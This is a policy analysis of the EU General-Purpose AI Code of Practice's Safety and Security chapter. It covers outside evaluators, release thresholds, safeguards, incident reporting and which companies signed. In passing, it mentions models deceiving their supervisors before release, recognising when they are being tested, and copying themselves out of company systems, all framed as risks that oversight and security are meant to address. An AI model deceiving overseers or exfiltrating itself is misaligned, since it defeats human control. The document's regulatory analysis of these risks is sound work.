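An evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to access. To count as independent, it must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and be free to reach its own conclusions. The chapter doesn't specify when fees amount to financial dependence. One contract probably isn't enough, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would be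 hard to call independent.

The company must give evaluators the same kind of support as its own testing teams:

- **Access:** where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, the raw scores behind its choice of words, and signals from inside the model. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information:** evaluators may need the model's instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.
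- **Time:** the chapter gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as suitable for most risks and methods.
- **Resources:** evaluators need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to fix bugs that could make the model look less capable than it is.

How much access a company must give outside evaluators depends largely on the word "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company therefore cannot use the word to refuse a form of access merely because it is inconvenient. If a test for hidden abilities only works with access to the model's internal signals, the company needs a better reason than cost to refuse.

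The first exception covers models similar to an existing one. The second applies when a company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying identified candidates. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of an outside test in its Model Report. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

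The second exception gives a company considerable discretion because the company sets the fee, the schedule and the confidentiality terms. Unattractive terms could drive away every good candidate. The AI Office could challenge a search that looked designed to fail, but it would first have to learn what the company had offered.

Timing is another limit. Samwald and colleagues require the full assessment, including outside tests, before a model goes on the market. During development, companies can use lighter tests that don't have to meet these standards. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any outsider examines it. This is a significant gap for loss of control, because a model can deceive the people supervising it before it is on sale.

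Evaluators also have less influence over a model's release than the second draft would have given them. That draft committed companies to take outside assessments into account in release decisions and to record any disagreement with the assessors. The final chapter requires a company to describe "whether and how" the evaluators' input informed its decision. A company could truthfully answer that it had not used their input, although it would have to tell its regulator so.

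### When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 lets a company skip outside testing for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reasoning is that fully testing a near copy would take up the time of scarce evaluators and reveal little. Smaller developers also had reasons to support this kind of exemption. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work on models derived from others.

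An imaginary company sells model A and wants to release B, a slightly smaller and cheaper successor. It hopes to avoid outside testing of B for cyber offence.

The company first has to show that A is a safe reference model. Unless A was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, it must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. In either case, the company must know A well, which the chapter assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think A's risks are unacceptable.

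Next, the company compares the two models. It must foresee no materially different way in which B could contribute to a serious cyberattack. It also runs B through quick, up-to-date benchmarks, with results such as these:

| Invented benchmark of 50 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 31 solved | 29 solved |
| Writing code to exploit them | 22 solved | 22 solved |
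| Attacking a simulated network | 15 solved | 16 solved |

B should score no higher than A on any benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. B solved one more task than A on the last test, which could be chance. The chapter also lets the company disregard a minor increase if it causes no material increase in risk. The company has a good case for doing so if the extra task was routine, but a weaker one if B was the first model to complete a whole attack without help.

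Finally, the company checks for other known differences that could materially increase the risk, such as weaker filters or a new ability to use tools. Its safety margin must be wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If B passes, the company can release it without outside cyber tests.

If the company trained B to work unsupervised for much longer than A, B could create new scenarios for loss of control. B would then need outside testing for that risk despite its smaller size, but not for cyber offence.

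The company itself chooses the benchmarks, decides whether a difference is material and predicts how people might misuse the model. It must then justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can question the reasoning, but the company doesn't have to wait for approval.

A bigger weakness is that Appendix 2 doesn't require an outsider to have tested the reference model. A model from before July 2025 might have had only internal tests, and a later one might have gone through the process without an outside evaluator because the company couldn't find one. If model A is the reference for model B, B could then be the reference for a third model, C, and C for a fourth. Several increases in risk, each too small to matter, could add up without any outside test. The company would have to stop if it had reasonable grounds to think the risk had grown, but the appendix doesn't require it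 to compare C with A.

The exemption is less useful for a major release, because a model that clearly beats its predecessors on relevant benchmarks will fail the comparison. The models most likely to have new dangerous abilities should therefore still face outside tests, as long as the benchmarks can detect those abilities.

### After release: Measure 3.5

Outside testing after release met less opposition at first, and the chairs noted that few respondents had objected to it in the first draft. It serves a different purpose from testing before release, because researchers can study how people use the model and pursue questions nobody thought of in the few weeks before launch.

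Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk
- that version's chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its chains of thought if available

A model's reasoning can reveal things that are missing from its answer, such as whether it has recognised a test. The version of a model with the fewest safeguards is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing dangerous ones. Testing it gives evaluators a better idea of what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards.

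"Free" access most likely means access without charge, since the same measure lets companies select evaluators and impose security conditions. Companies can set stricter conditions for the version with the fewest safeguards. They may provide access online, on their premises or on their own hardware, or by letting anyone download the model. The similarity exemption also applies here, so companies don't have to provide this access to an exempt model for the risk in question.

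The second draft had suggested a target of giving evaluators access within 30 days of a formal request. The chairs abandoned this target, along with other performance indicators, in March 2025, and Measure 3.5 contains no equivalent deadline. The word "non-restrictive", which Microsoft had objected to, also disappeared. Companies must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, but they write the criteria themselves and decide how many evaluators are enough.

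Evaluators gained more on publication. The indicator proposed in the second draft would have let them publish after 60 days' notice. Under the final measure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The company first decides whether a longer delay is necessary, and the measure sets no upper limit on it.

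A signatory also promises not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. For example, it could not close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's public disclosure procedure. The company may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it needs their permission to train models on their tests.

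This protection has a gap that matters for small organisations. A company that dislikes a published result can exclude the evaluator from the next round without suing anyone or closing an account. The evaluator would struggle to prove that this was retaliation, because the company sets the selection criteria.

Evaluators who test a model before its release have weaker and less detailed written protection than those who test it afterwards. The second draft guaranteed that pre-release evaluators could report results independently and would not face retaliation. Appendix 3.5 contains neither guarantee, although it bars companies from storing or analysing the tests without permission. The rules on Model Reports let evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, but only as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

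### Evidence from practice

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little a developer's public report can reveal about outside testing. According to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google published a safety report on the model on 16 April 2025 without mentioning external tests. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. Google had also declined to tell Fortune whether the UK's AI Security Institute was involved.

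The episode came before the Code, so it cannot show that Google broke a commitment under it. The final chapter would require Google to tell the AI Office, in its Model Report, what access it gave its evaluators and why it chose them. But the published summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, so a signatory could meet every reporting duty and leave the public knowing no more than it did in April 2025.

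The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the testing practices of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the Code's rules on bringing out a model's full abilities. Those rules concern how thorough a test is, and a developer could satisfy them with its own staff. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether outside evaluators got the access they needed.

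Outsiders can check two requirements without seeing a Model Report. A signatory must publish the criteria it uses to choose evaluators after a model's release, and it must publish a disclosure procedure that includes the limit of 30 business days. Unless its models are exempt, a company that has not published both is not following Measure 3.5. Even when both are public, outsiders cannot see details such as how many evaluators applied, how many the company accepted and whether they received the model version with the fewest safeguards. The AI Office can now demand those details.

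## The rule on whether a model may be released

Measure 4.2 of the Safety and Security chapter allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This matters because testing makes a release safer only if a bad result can stop it. Most of the other commitments either prepare for the signatory's decision or help the AI Office check it.

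### The Framework

A company starts by writing its Framework under Commitment 1. Samwald and colleagues require it to cover:

- the points in a model's life when the company will run extra, lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training compute
- the tiers and other criteria it will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and its reasons for choosing them
- an outline of the safeguards it would need at each tier
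- an estimate of when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
- who in the company is responsible for each part of the process

The estimate of when a company will pass a risk tier matters because some safeguards take months to build. A company that expects to pass a cyber tier next spring can't credibly wait until then to improve its security. It may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

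The company must finish the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, the company reviews whether the Framework suits the models it expects to have over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed its own rules. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them. If a serious incident casts doubt on a model's safety, the company does the review sooner.

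### Estimating the risk

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The company first collects information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as incident records, expert interviews and forecasts. It then tests the model and works out the steps by which the model could cause harm. In one cyber offence scenario, a criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and then put the hospital's computers out of action. Finally, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

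The tests must be reproducible and give a reasonable indication of what the model does outside the laboratory. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. If the criminal group in the scenario could write software that lets the model run commands and check the results, the testers need similar software.

The estimate can be a number, such as a percentage range, or a word, such as "moderate". A word is easier to defend, since nobody can show that a "moderate" risk was actually 3 per cent. A number could also be falsely precise, because a score on simulated attacks doesn't measure how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets will protect themselves. This is probably why the drafters based the release decision mainly on capabilities, which a company can measure directly.

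### Tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, the company defines tiers for each risk in terms of what a model can do, and may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must assess, but the company can use different criteria for any other risk if tiers don't suit it.

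A model that reaches a tier isn't automatically too dangerous to release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, offers developers a template in its *Safety Security Framework*. The template defines an "unacceptable" tier as one at which the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures", so a company could still release a model at that tier if its safeguards were good enough. The company has to explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether to release a model, and it has to judge the model's combined risk as well as each risk separately.

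It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests missed something, or people manage to disable the safeguards. The chapter requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

If a risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the company to hold back the model, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. The company then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The same rule covers further development and use of the model, although a full assessment is required only before release and in certain cases afterwards. Decisions made earlier in development can therefore be based on the lighter tests.

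### An invented example

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron. The company's Framework includes a test in which a model attacks 20 simulated company networks. Heron reaches the second cyber tier if it completes an attack without human help on at least 10 of them. To allow for error, the company will act as if Heron has reached the tier once it succeeds on 7. The company may then release Heron only if testers who try to get around its safeguards complete no more than 2 attacks out of 20.

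| Stage | Attacks completed | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Light test halfway through training | 2 of 20 | Continues training |
| Light test at the end of training | 5 of 20 | Starts building the safeguards it planned for the tier |
| Full test without refusals and with better tools | 8 of 20 | Treats the tier as reached |
| Test by outside evaluators | 9 of 20 | Treats the tier as reached |
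| First test of the safeguards | 6 of 20 | Delays release, improves its filters and limits some uses to vetted customers |
| Second test of the safeguards | 1 of 20 | Decides that the risk is acceptable and releases Heron |

Heron never completed 10 attacks, so without the margin the company could have released it with no new safeguards. The margin matters because a test with 20 attempts is noisy. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 per cent, which puts it exactly at the tier. If each attempt is independent, the model will score 9 or lower in about 41 per cent of tests, but 6 or lower in only about 6 per cent. Moving the line from 10 to 7 makes the company much less likely to miss a model that belongs in the tier. This calculation accounts only for chance, however. If the testers used poor tools, Heron's scores would be too low every time, and the company would need a wider margin.

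The last result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the safeguards failed against one attack in five, about 7 per cent of 20-attack tests would still show no more than one failure. The AI Office could reasonably ask the company for a larger test.

### Safeguards and protection against theft

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that hold up when people deliberately attack them. The chapter suggests filtering the training data, monitoring what goes into and comes out of the model, training it to refuse some requests, and opening access in stages. Whether a safeguard holds up depends on how the company releases the model. Heron runs on the company's own servers, so users can't switch off its filters. If people could download Heron, they could run it without the filters and retrain it not to refuse. The chapter doesn't forbid such a release, but the company would need a safety case that didn't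 depend on removable safeguards.

A thief would get Heron without its filters too, which is why Commitment 6 deals with security. The company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it will protect the model against. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, whom the glossary describes as comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have substantial infrastructure for attacks but no access to the company.

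The third draft required security level SL3, which was meant to stop a similar attacker, so removing it loosened the chapter less than it first appears. Protection against state hackers is less certain. A company must include "other expected threat actors" in its goal, but it decides for itself whether it expects an intelligence service to try to steal its model.

The goal must also cover insiders, including the model if it tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. An appendix lists specific protections, such as a register of every copy of the model, strong encryption, background checks on staff, and isolated environments for running the model. A company can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same objective. It doesn't have to protect a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

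### What the AI Office and the public see

Before release, the company writes a Model Report under Commitment 7. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For Heron, one such condition would be someone publishing a reliable way around its filters. The company would then have to update the report and reassess the risk. The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

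The AI Office can check the company's interpretation of its tests. The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. In Heron's case, it might find from the samples that several attacks failed because of a software fault in the test, which would mean the true score was higher.

The company's report is due by the time the model goes on the market, which could mean the same day. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version gives the reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office may therefore read most of the evidence after customers have started to use the model. It can act on what it finds, but the company doesn't need its permission to release the model.

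Commitment 10 gives the public much less. A company publishes a summary of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. CSET criticises these limits for reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The criticism is fair, because when a company decides that publishing is unnecessary, outsiders can't tell whether its threshold is strict or lenient.

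### Who in the company is responsible

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the risks are managed. Senior managers in areas such as research and product development manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. Internal auditors or an equivalent body check that the arrangement works. If Heron's head of product wanted to launch after the first test of the safeguards, the risk officer, who would have no product deadline to meet, could object.

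A company that follows this model is presumed to meet the measure on responsibilities, but it can organise the work differently. Even so, Latham & Watkins warn that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing arrangements. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment with a checklist for companies. It concentrates on the four roles, which it says most need clarification.

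The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's examples of such a culture include not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, the company reports serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

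| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the incident, even indirectly. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

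The deadline is longer for a death than for a stolen model. One explanation is that a stolen model or a damaged power grid can keep causing harm while the authorities wait, whereas it may take longer to establish what part a model played in a death.

The categories are still open to dispute. Suppose an attack with Heron's help cuts off a city's electricity for six hours. The company could say that the disruption wasn't irreversible, so the two-day deadline didn't apply, though it would probably still have to report a cybersecurity breach within five days. Latham & Watkins also note that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway.

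### How the rule changed between drafts

The basic idea survived from the first draft to the last, but the drafters loosened several of the duties around it.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | First draft: at least one tier where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Third draft: acceptable and unacceptable tiers | At least one measurable tier the model hasn't reached; the company explains how it uses its tiers |
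| Link between abilities and safeguards | Second draft: a given ability requires certain safeguards, tracked by performance indicators | An outline of the safeguards for each tier, with no indicators |
| Decision to release | A separate measure or commitment in the first two drafts | Part of Commitment 4 |
| Early report | Third draft: a first risk assessment within four weeks of notifying the Commission | A Framework within four weeks; the full assessment comes before release |
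| Near misses | Third draft: companies report them | Companies consider them when assessing risks and include any relevant pattern in incident reports |
| Whistleblowers | A separate measure or commitment in the first two drafts | An example of a healthy risk culture |

The change to the tiers is substantive. In the third draft, as Lexis+ describes it, a company had to separate acceptable tiers from unacceptable ones, which forced it to name a level of ability at which it would not release a model without further safeguards. Under the final text, a company could define a tier its models had not reached and attach fairly modest safeguards to it. It would still have to justify that choice, but it could more easily avoid saying clearly what it considered unacceptable.

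The final text comes close to what Microsoft had asked for on early reports and near misses. For safety researchers, the loss of the early assessment is more serious than the change on near misses, though the forecasts in the Framework partly make up for it.

The demotion of whistleblowing probably matters less than it looks. The final chapter states that EU whistleblower law continues to apply, so employees keep their legal protection, though they lost a specific promise from each signatory.

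*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, also reports that the final Code "stripped back" the detail on Frameworks in favour of general principles, which made it less clear. Companies had asked for this flexibility, but it leaves them uncertain about what the regulator will accept.

### Companies set their own limits

The imaginary company decided that Heron needed stronger safeguards at 10 successful attacks out of 20. If it had chosen 14, with a margin that began at 11, it could have released Heron, with its scores of 8 and 9, without the stronger safeguards. Both sets of numbers are measurable and concern capabilities. The chapter doesn't define "acceptable" or set a minimum standard for any risk.

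One of ALLAI's main criticisms of the Code is that letting providers decide which systemic risks are acceptable creates a "dangerous sliding scale". ALLAI also calls acceptable systemic risk a new category in the AI Act. This is true of Article 55, which mentions assessing and mitigating risks but not accepting them. But Article 9 already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the idea was not new to EU lawmakers. Without some notion of acceptable risk, a company could never release anything, because safeguards cannot reduce a risk to zero.

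The usual reply to ALLAI's main point is that companies must choose their limits in advance. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, describes the criteria as the provider's own but "pre-determined". CSET argues that this prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. It adds that almost no company had defined its acceptable level of risk before the Code, so even a self-imposed limit is an improvement.

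CSET overstates the point, because a company can update its Framework. It has to explain the change in a log and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, but the chapter doesn't clearly require it to wait before relying on a new threshold. The company in the example could see Heron score 9, raise the tier to 14 and release the model a few weeks later. This would be risky, because it would leave a dated record of the change, and most companies would hesitate to give a regulator that kind of evidence.

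A larger problem with the reply is that a company could choose a reckless threshold years in advance, justify it at length and show it to the AI Office. Fixing the criteria early keeps a company consistent but doesn't make its standard a good one. The chapter depends on the AI Office to challenge bad standards. The office can compare several developers' Frameworks and ask why one tolerates far more risk than the rest, and the requirement that a Framework be "state-of-the-art" gives the office a basis for objecting. But the comparison wouldn't expose a lenient threshold if every developer had chosen one.

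The drafters would have struggled to set common limits themselves. They would have needed good evidence of how test scores relate to real harm, and a test that was demanding in 2025 could be trivial a year later. Companies would also have had a stronger case that the Code went beyond the law.

### The claim that the Code exceeds the AI Act

Many companies and some lawyers thought the Code already went beyond the AI Act. Martin Ebers gave the fullest legal version of this argument, about the third draft, in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). He called the Code a possible "Trojan horse" because it could introduce duties that lawmakers had never agreed to, such as the outside assessment of systemic risks and two measures on copyright. He stressed that the duties might well be reasonable, but objected that the Commission would have to approve the Code through an implementing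 act, which under EU law can't add to the legislation it implements.

Ebers's constitutional argument depended on the Commission approving the Code through an implementing act. The Commission never adopted one, so the problem he described did not arise. His prediction that the Code would shape how the Commission enforces the Act was sounder. If a company refuses to sign, the AI Office may still measure its alternative way of complying against the Code.

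After the final text came out, Meta repeated its earlier complaint that the Code went beyond the Act. According to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, the company also objected to legal uncertainty, and Joel Kaplan called the Code overreach.

CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission found, in its formal opinion of 1 August 2025, that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a code could adequately cover those duties and still require too much.

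The release rule is easier to defend than outside testing. Article 55 requires a company to mitigate systemic risks, and it would be strange to read that duty as letting a company release a model whose risks it had judged unacceptable. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Measure 4.2 requires the company to take the same steps on its own initiative. The Act even supports applying the rule to development, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use.

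The objection is stronger against details that the Act does not mention, such as the four internal roles or the five random samples. But a code that only repeated the Act would be useless to the companies that rely on it. CCIA Europe's own statement on the final Code, quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025), describes the Act as "badly in need of clear guidance". The fair test is whether a measure helps to carry out a duty in the Act, and a reasonable lawyer could conclude that most of the chapter passes.

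### How well the rule fits AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's software, with little human supervision. Both the European Commission's first draft and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentioned the possibility of separate measures for models used in agents. The final chapter has no such measures and applies the same process to every model.

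Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that this process covers agents better than much of the AI Act does. Companies must test a model with the tools and software it is likely to be used with, look for unexpected behaviour, and consider dangers such as collusion between AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code sets extensive requirements on misuse by criminals, a subject to which the Act gives relatively little attention.

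Their main doubt is whether a company can judge a model's risks before it goes on the market, as the release rule assumes. Some risks appear only once another firm has built the model into a particular agent. Heron's developer might test it with a browser and a programming tool. A customer could later connect hundreds of copies to its own payment system and let them work overnight, and the developer might never learn of it.

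Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices. The first attempt lost money, but a later version with better models and oversight did much better there. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were trivial and the experiment had nothing to do with systemic risk, but it shows that a system that does well in one setting can do badly in another.

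The chapter offers some protection against this. A company must update its Model Report if new tools or new uses materially change what the model can do, and must monitor its model after release. But it must monitor the model inside AI systems only when it provides or uses those systems itself. For agents that other firms build, the chapter lists methods to consider, including user feedback and channels for reporting problems. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that companies can't complete risk management for agents before release and must keep refining it once the agents are in use. The chapter allows for that approach, but it works only if the firms that build agents tell the model's developer what they have seen.

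## Which developers signed, and on what terms

The AI Office asked companies that already had general-purpose models on the market to sign the Code before 1 August 2025, three weeks after it came out. Euronews reported 26 initial signatories that day. Most of the best-known Western developers signed the whole Code, but Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The dates in the table show when a company's position was public, which may be some days after it made the decision.

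| Developer | What it signed | Position public by | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole Code | 22 July 2025 | The Code reflects its existing safety practices and could help Europe build its AI industry |
| Anthropic | Whole Code | 22 July 2025 | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Mistral | Whole Code | 22 July 2025 | None known |
| Google | Whole Code | 30 July 2025 | Hopes the Code will give Europeans access to good AI tools, but has reservations |
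| Microsoft | Whole Code | 1 August 2025 | Wanted "to find a way to be supportive" |
| Amazon | Whole Code | 1 August 2025 | None known |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | 31 July 2025 | Supports AI safety but calls the copyright provisions over-reach |
| Meta | Nothing | 18 July 2025 | Legal uncertainties and measures beyond the AI Act |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese developers | Nothing | Not on the list | None known |

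All of these positions were the same on the European Commission's list of 9 September 2026.

### What the signatories said

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented the safety chapter as close to what they already did. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced that the company would sign if the AI Board approved "the current version". OpenAI wrote that signing would reinforce existing measures such as its Preparedness Framework, its network of outside red-teamers and its system cards, which report what a model can do and which risks the company tested for. But most of the statement promotes other plans, including data centres, a version of ChatGPT for schools and national start-up funds. On regulation, OpenAI mainly asked for simpler compliance for European start-ups. The safety chapter barely affects them, because few train models above the compute threshold.

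Anthropic said that the Frameworks required by the Code "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it singled out the assessment of catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its reservation was that the Code should be able to change as Anthropic's policy had. The company had revised that policy several times in less than two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards covered.

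Anthropic also wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to set common standards for evaluations. It called the Forum a third-party organisation, but the Forum is an industry group that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum would probably not count as independent under the Code's rules for outside evaluators.

Both statements fit the chapter's origins, because its authors had borrowed ideas from the two companies' policies. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of how much a company had to change. A developer that has already written most of the required documents gives up less by signing, and it may gain if its rivals have to write them too.

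Mistral's decision to sign is harder to explain, because its chief executive had signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Less than three weeks later, on 22 July, MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Mistral and OpenAI had already committed to signing the code. He may have only wanted the duties postponed and, when the Commission refused, chosen the easiest way to meet them.

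Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, which campaign groups had criticised as privileged access. Amazon declined to comment for a Euronews report on 23 July, and was among the first signatories on 1 August.

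### Google's reservations

Google was the most openly reluctant of the companies that signed the whole Code. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* conceded that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had. But the company remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe, for example through departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals", and requirements that expose trade secrets.

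The first example has nothing to do with the safety chapter. The third could equally refer to that chapter's Model Reports and outside evaluators or to the documentation form in the Transparency chapter. The second is puzzling, because a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Google may have meant the extra weeks its own managers would wait for test results, in which case it was repeating its old complaint about outside assessments in milder words.

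Google also cited an estimate that AI could add 8 per cent, or €1.4 trillion a year, to Europe's economy by 2034. It did not say how much of this gain the Code might cost. Anthropic had used a similar figure, more than a trillion euros a year by the mid-2030s, in a statement that praised the Code for preserving innovation. Both figures are estimates of AI's value, so they don't show whether the Code is a burden.

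Google had reservations about the Code, but MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that the company would sign in full and would not opt out of any measure. Google promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate", so it evidently expected to keep arguing about how the office would apply the text.

### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, who had rejected the second draft in February, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the final Code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes his opening line, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." His reasons were that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

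Kaplan didn't name a chapter in the published parts of the post, but there are some signs that he had the safety chapter in mind. He warned that the Code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe", and the safety chapter is the only one written specifically for frontier models. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) lists Meta's Llama among the models the chapter covers. Meta also had a particular reason to dislike the chapter. Because Meta let people download Llama, it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable by relying on filters that users could remove.

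The Commission would have let Meta sign the Transparency and Copyright chapters without the safety chapter. Meta's refusal of all three suggests either that it also objected to the copyright or transparency terms, or that it wanted to reject the whole Code for political reasons. The public evidence doesn't show which, and it would be a mistake to treat the refusal as an objection to the safety chapter alone.

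Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty is partly right, since signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a developer will be found compliant. But without the Code, Meta has to rely on the vaguer wording of Article 55. Refusing to sign left Meta freer to decide how to comply, but less sure that its approach would meet the law's requirements.

Kaplan also argued that the Code exceeds the Act. This argument is stronger for outside testing than for the rule on releasing models. He did not say which measures he meant, at least in the passages the press quoted.

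According to TipRanks, he also cited 44 large European companies that had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Their letter was about the timing of the Act and did not discuss the safety measures, and at least one of those companies, Mistral, signed the Code. The letter therefore supports a general complaint about EU regulation, but not Meta's complaint about the Code.

In 2026 Meta signed a separate code under the AI Act, on marking AI-generated content, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, according to the European Commission. This makes it more likely that Meta objected to something specific in the 2025 Code rather than to such codes in general, although its attitude to Brussels could also have changed in the intervening year.

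### xAI and the copyright chapter

xAI made its choice two weeks after Meta. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. It did not specify what was wrong with the Transparency chapter, which it also left unsigned.

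xAI, at least, found copyright harder to accept than safety. Copyright also seems to have been more contested than safety during the drafting, and Google put it first among its reservations. The Commission's list shows no company that opted out of safety alone.

xAI could have found the safety chapter demanding and still signed it, because the alternative was to work out for itself what the AI Office would consider an adequate risk assessment. Signing is most useful where the law is least clear, and Article 55 is vaguer than the duty to have a copyright policy. On copyright, xAI may have thought that its own policy would satisfy the Act with less burden. Publishers and authors might also use a developer's copyright promises in disputes over training data.

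The safety chapter lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a developer that tolerates high risk can sign it without immediately changing its standard. The copyright commitments leave less room for a company's own standards. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter is therefore good evidence that a company that disliked the rest of the Code found this chapter acceptable, but it can't show whether the chapter was strict.

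### What companies gained by signing

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". A signatory still has to write a Framework and Model Reports, but it doesn't have to design its own method and persuade the AI Office that the method is adequate.

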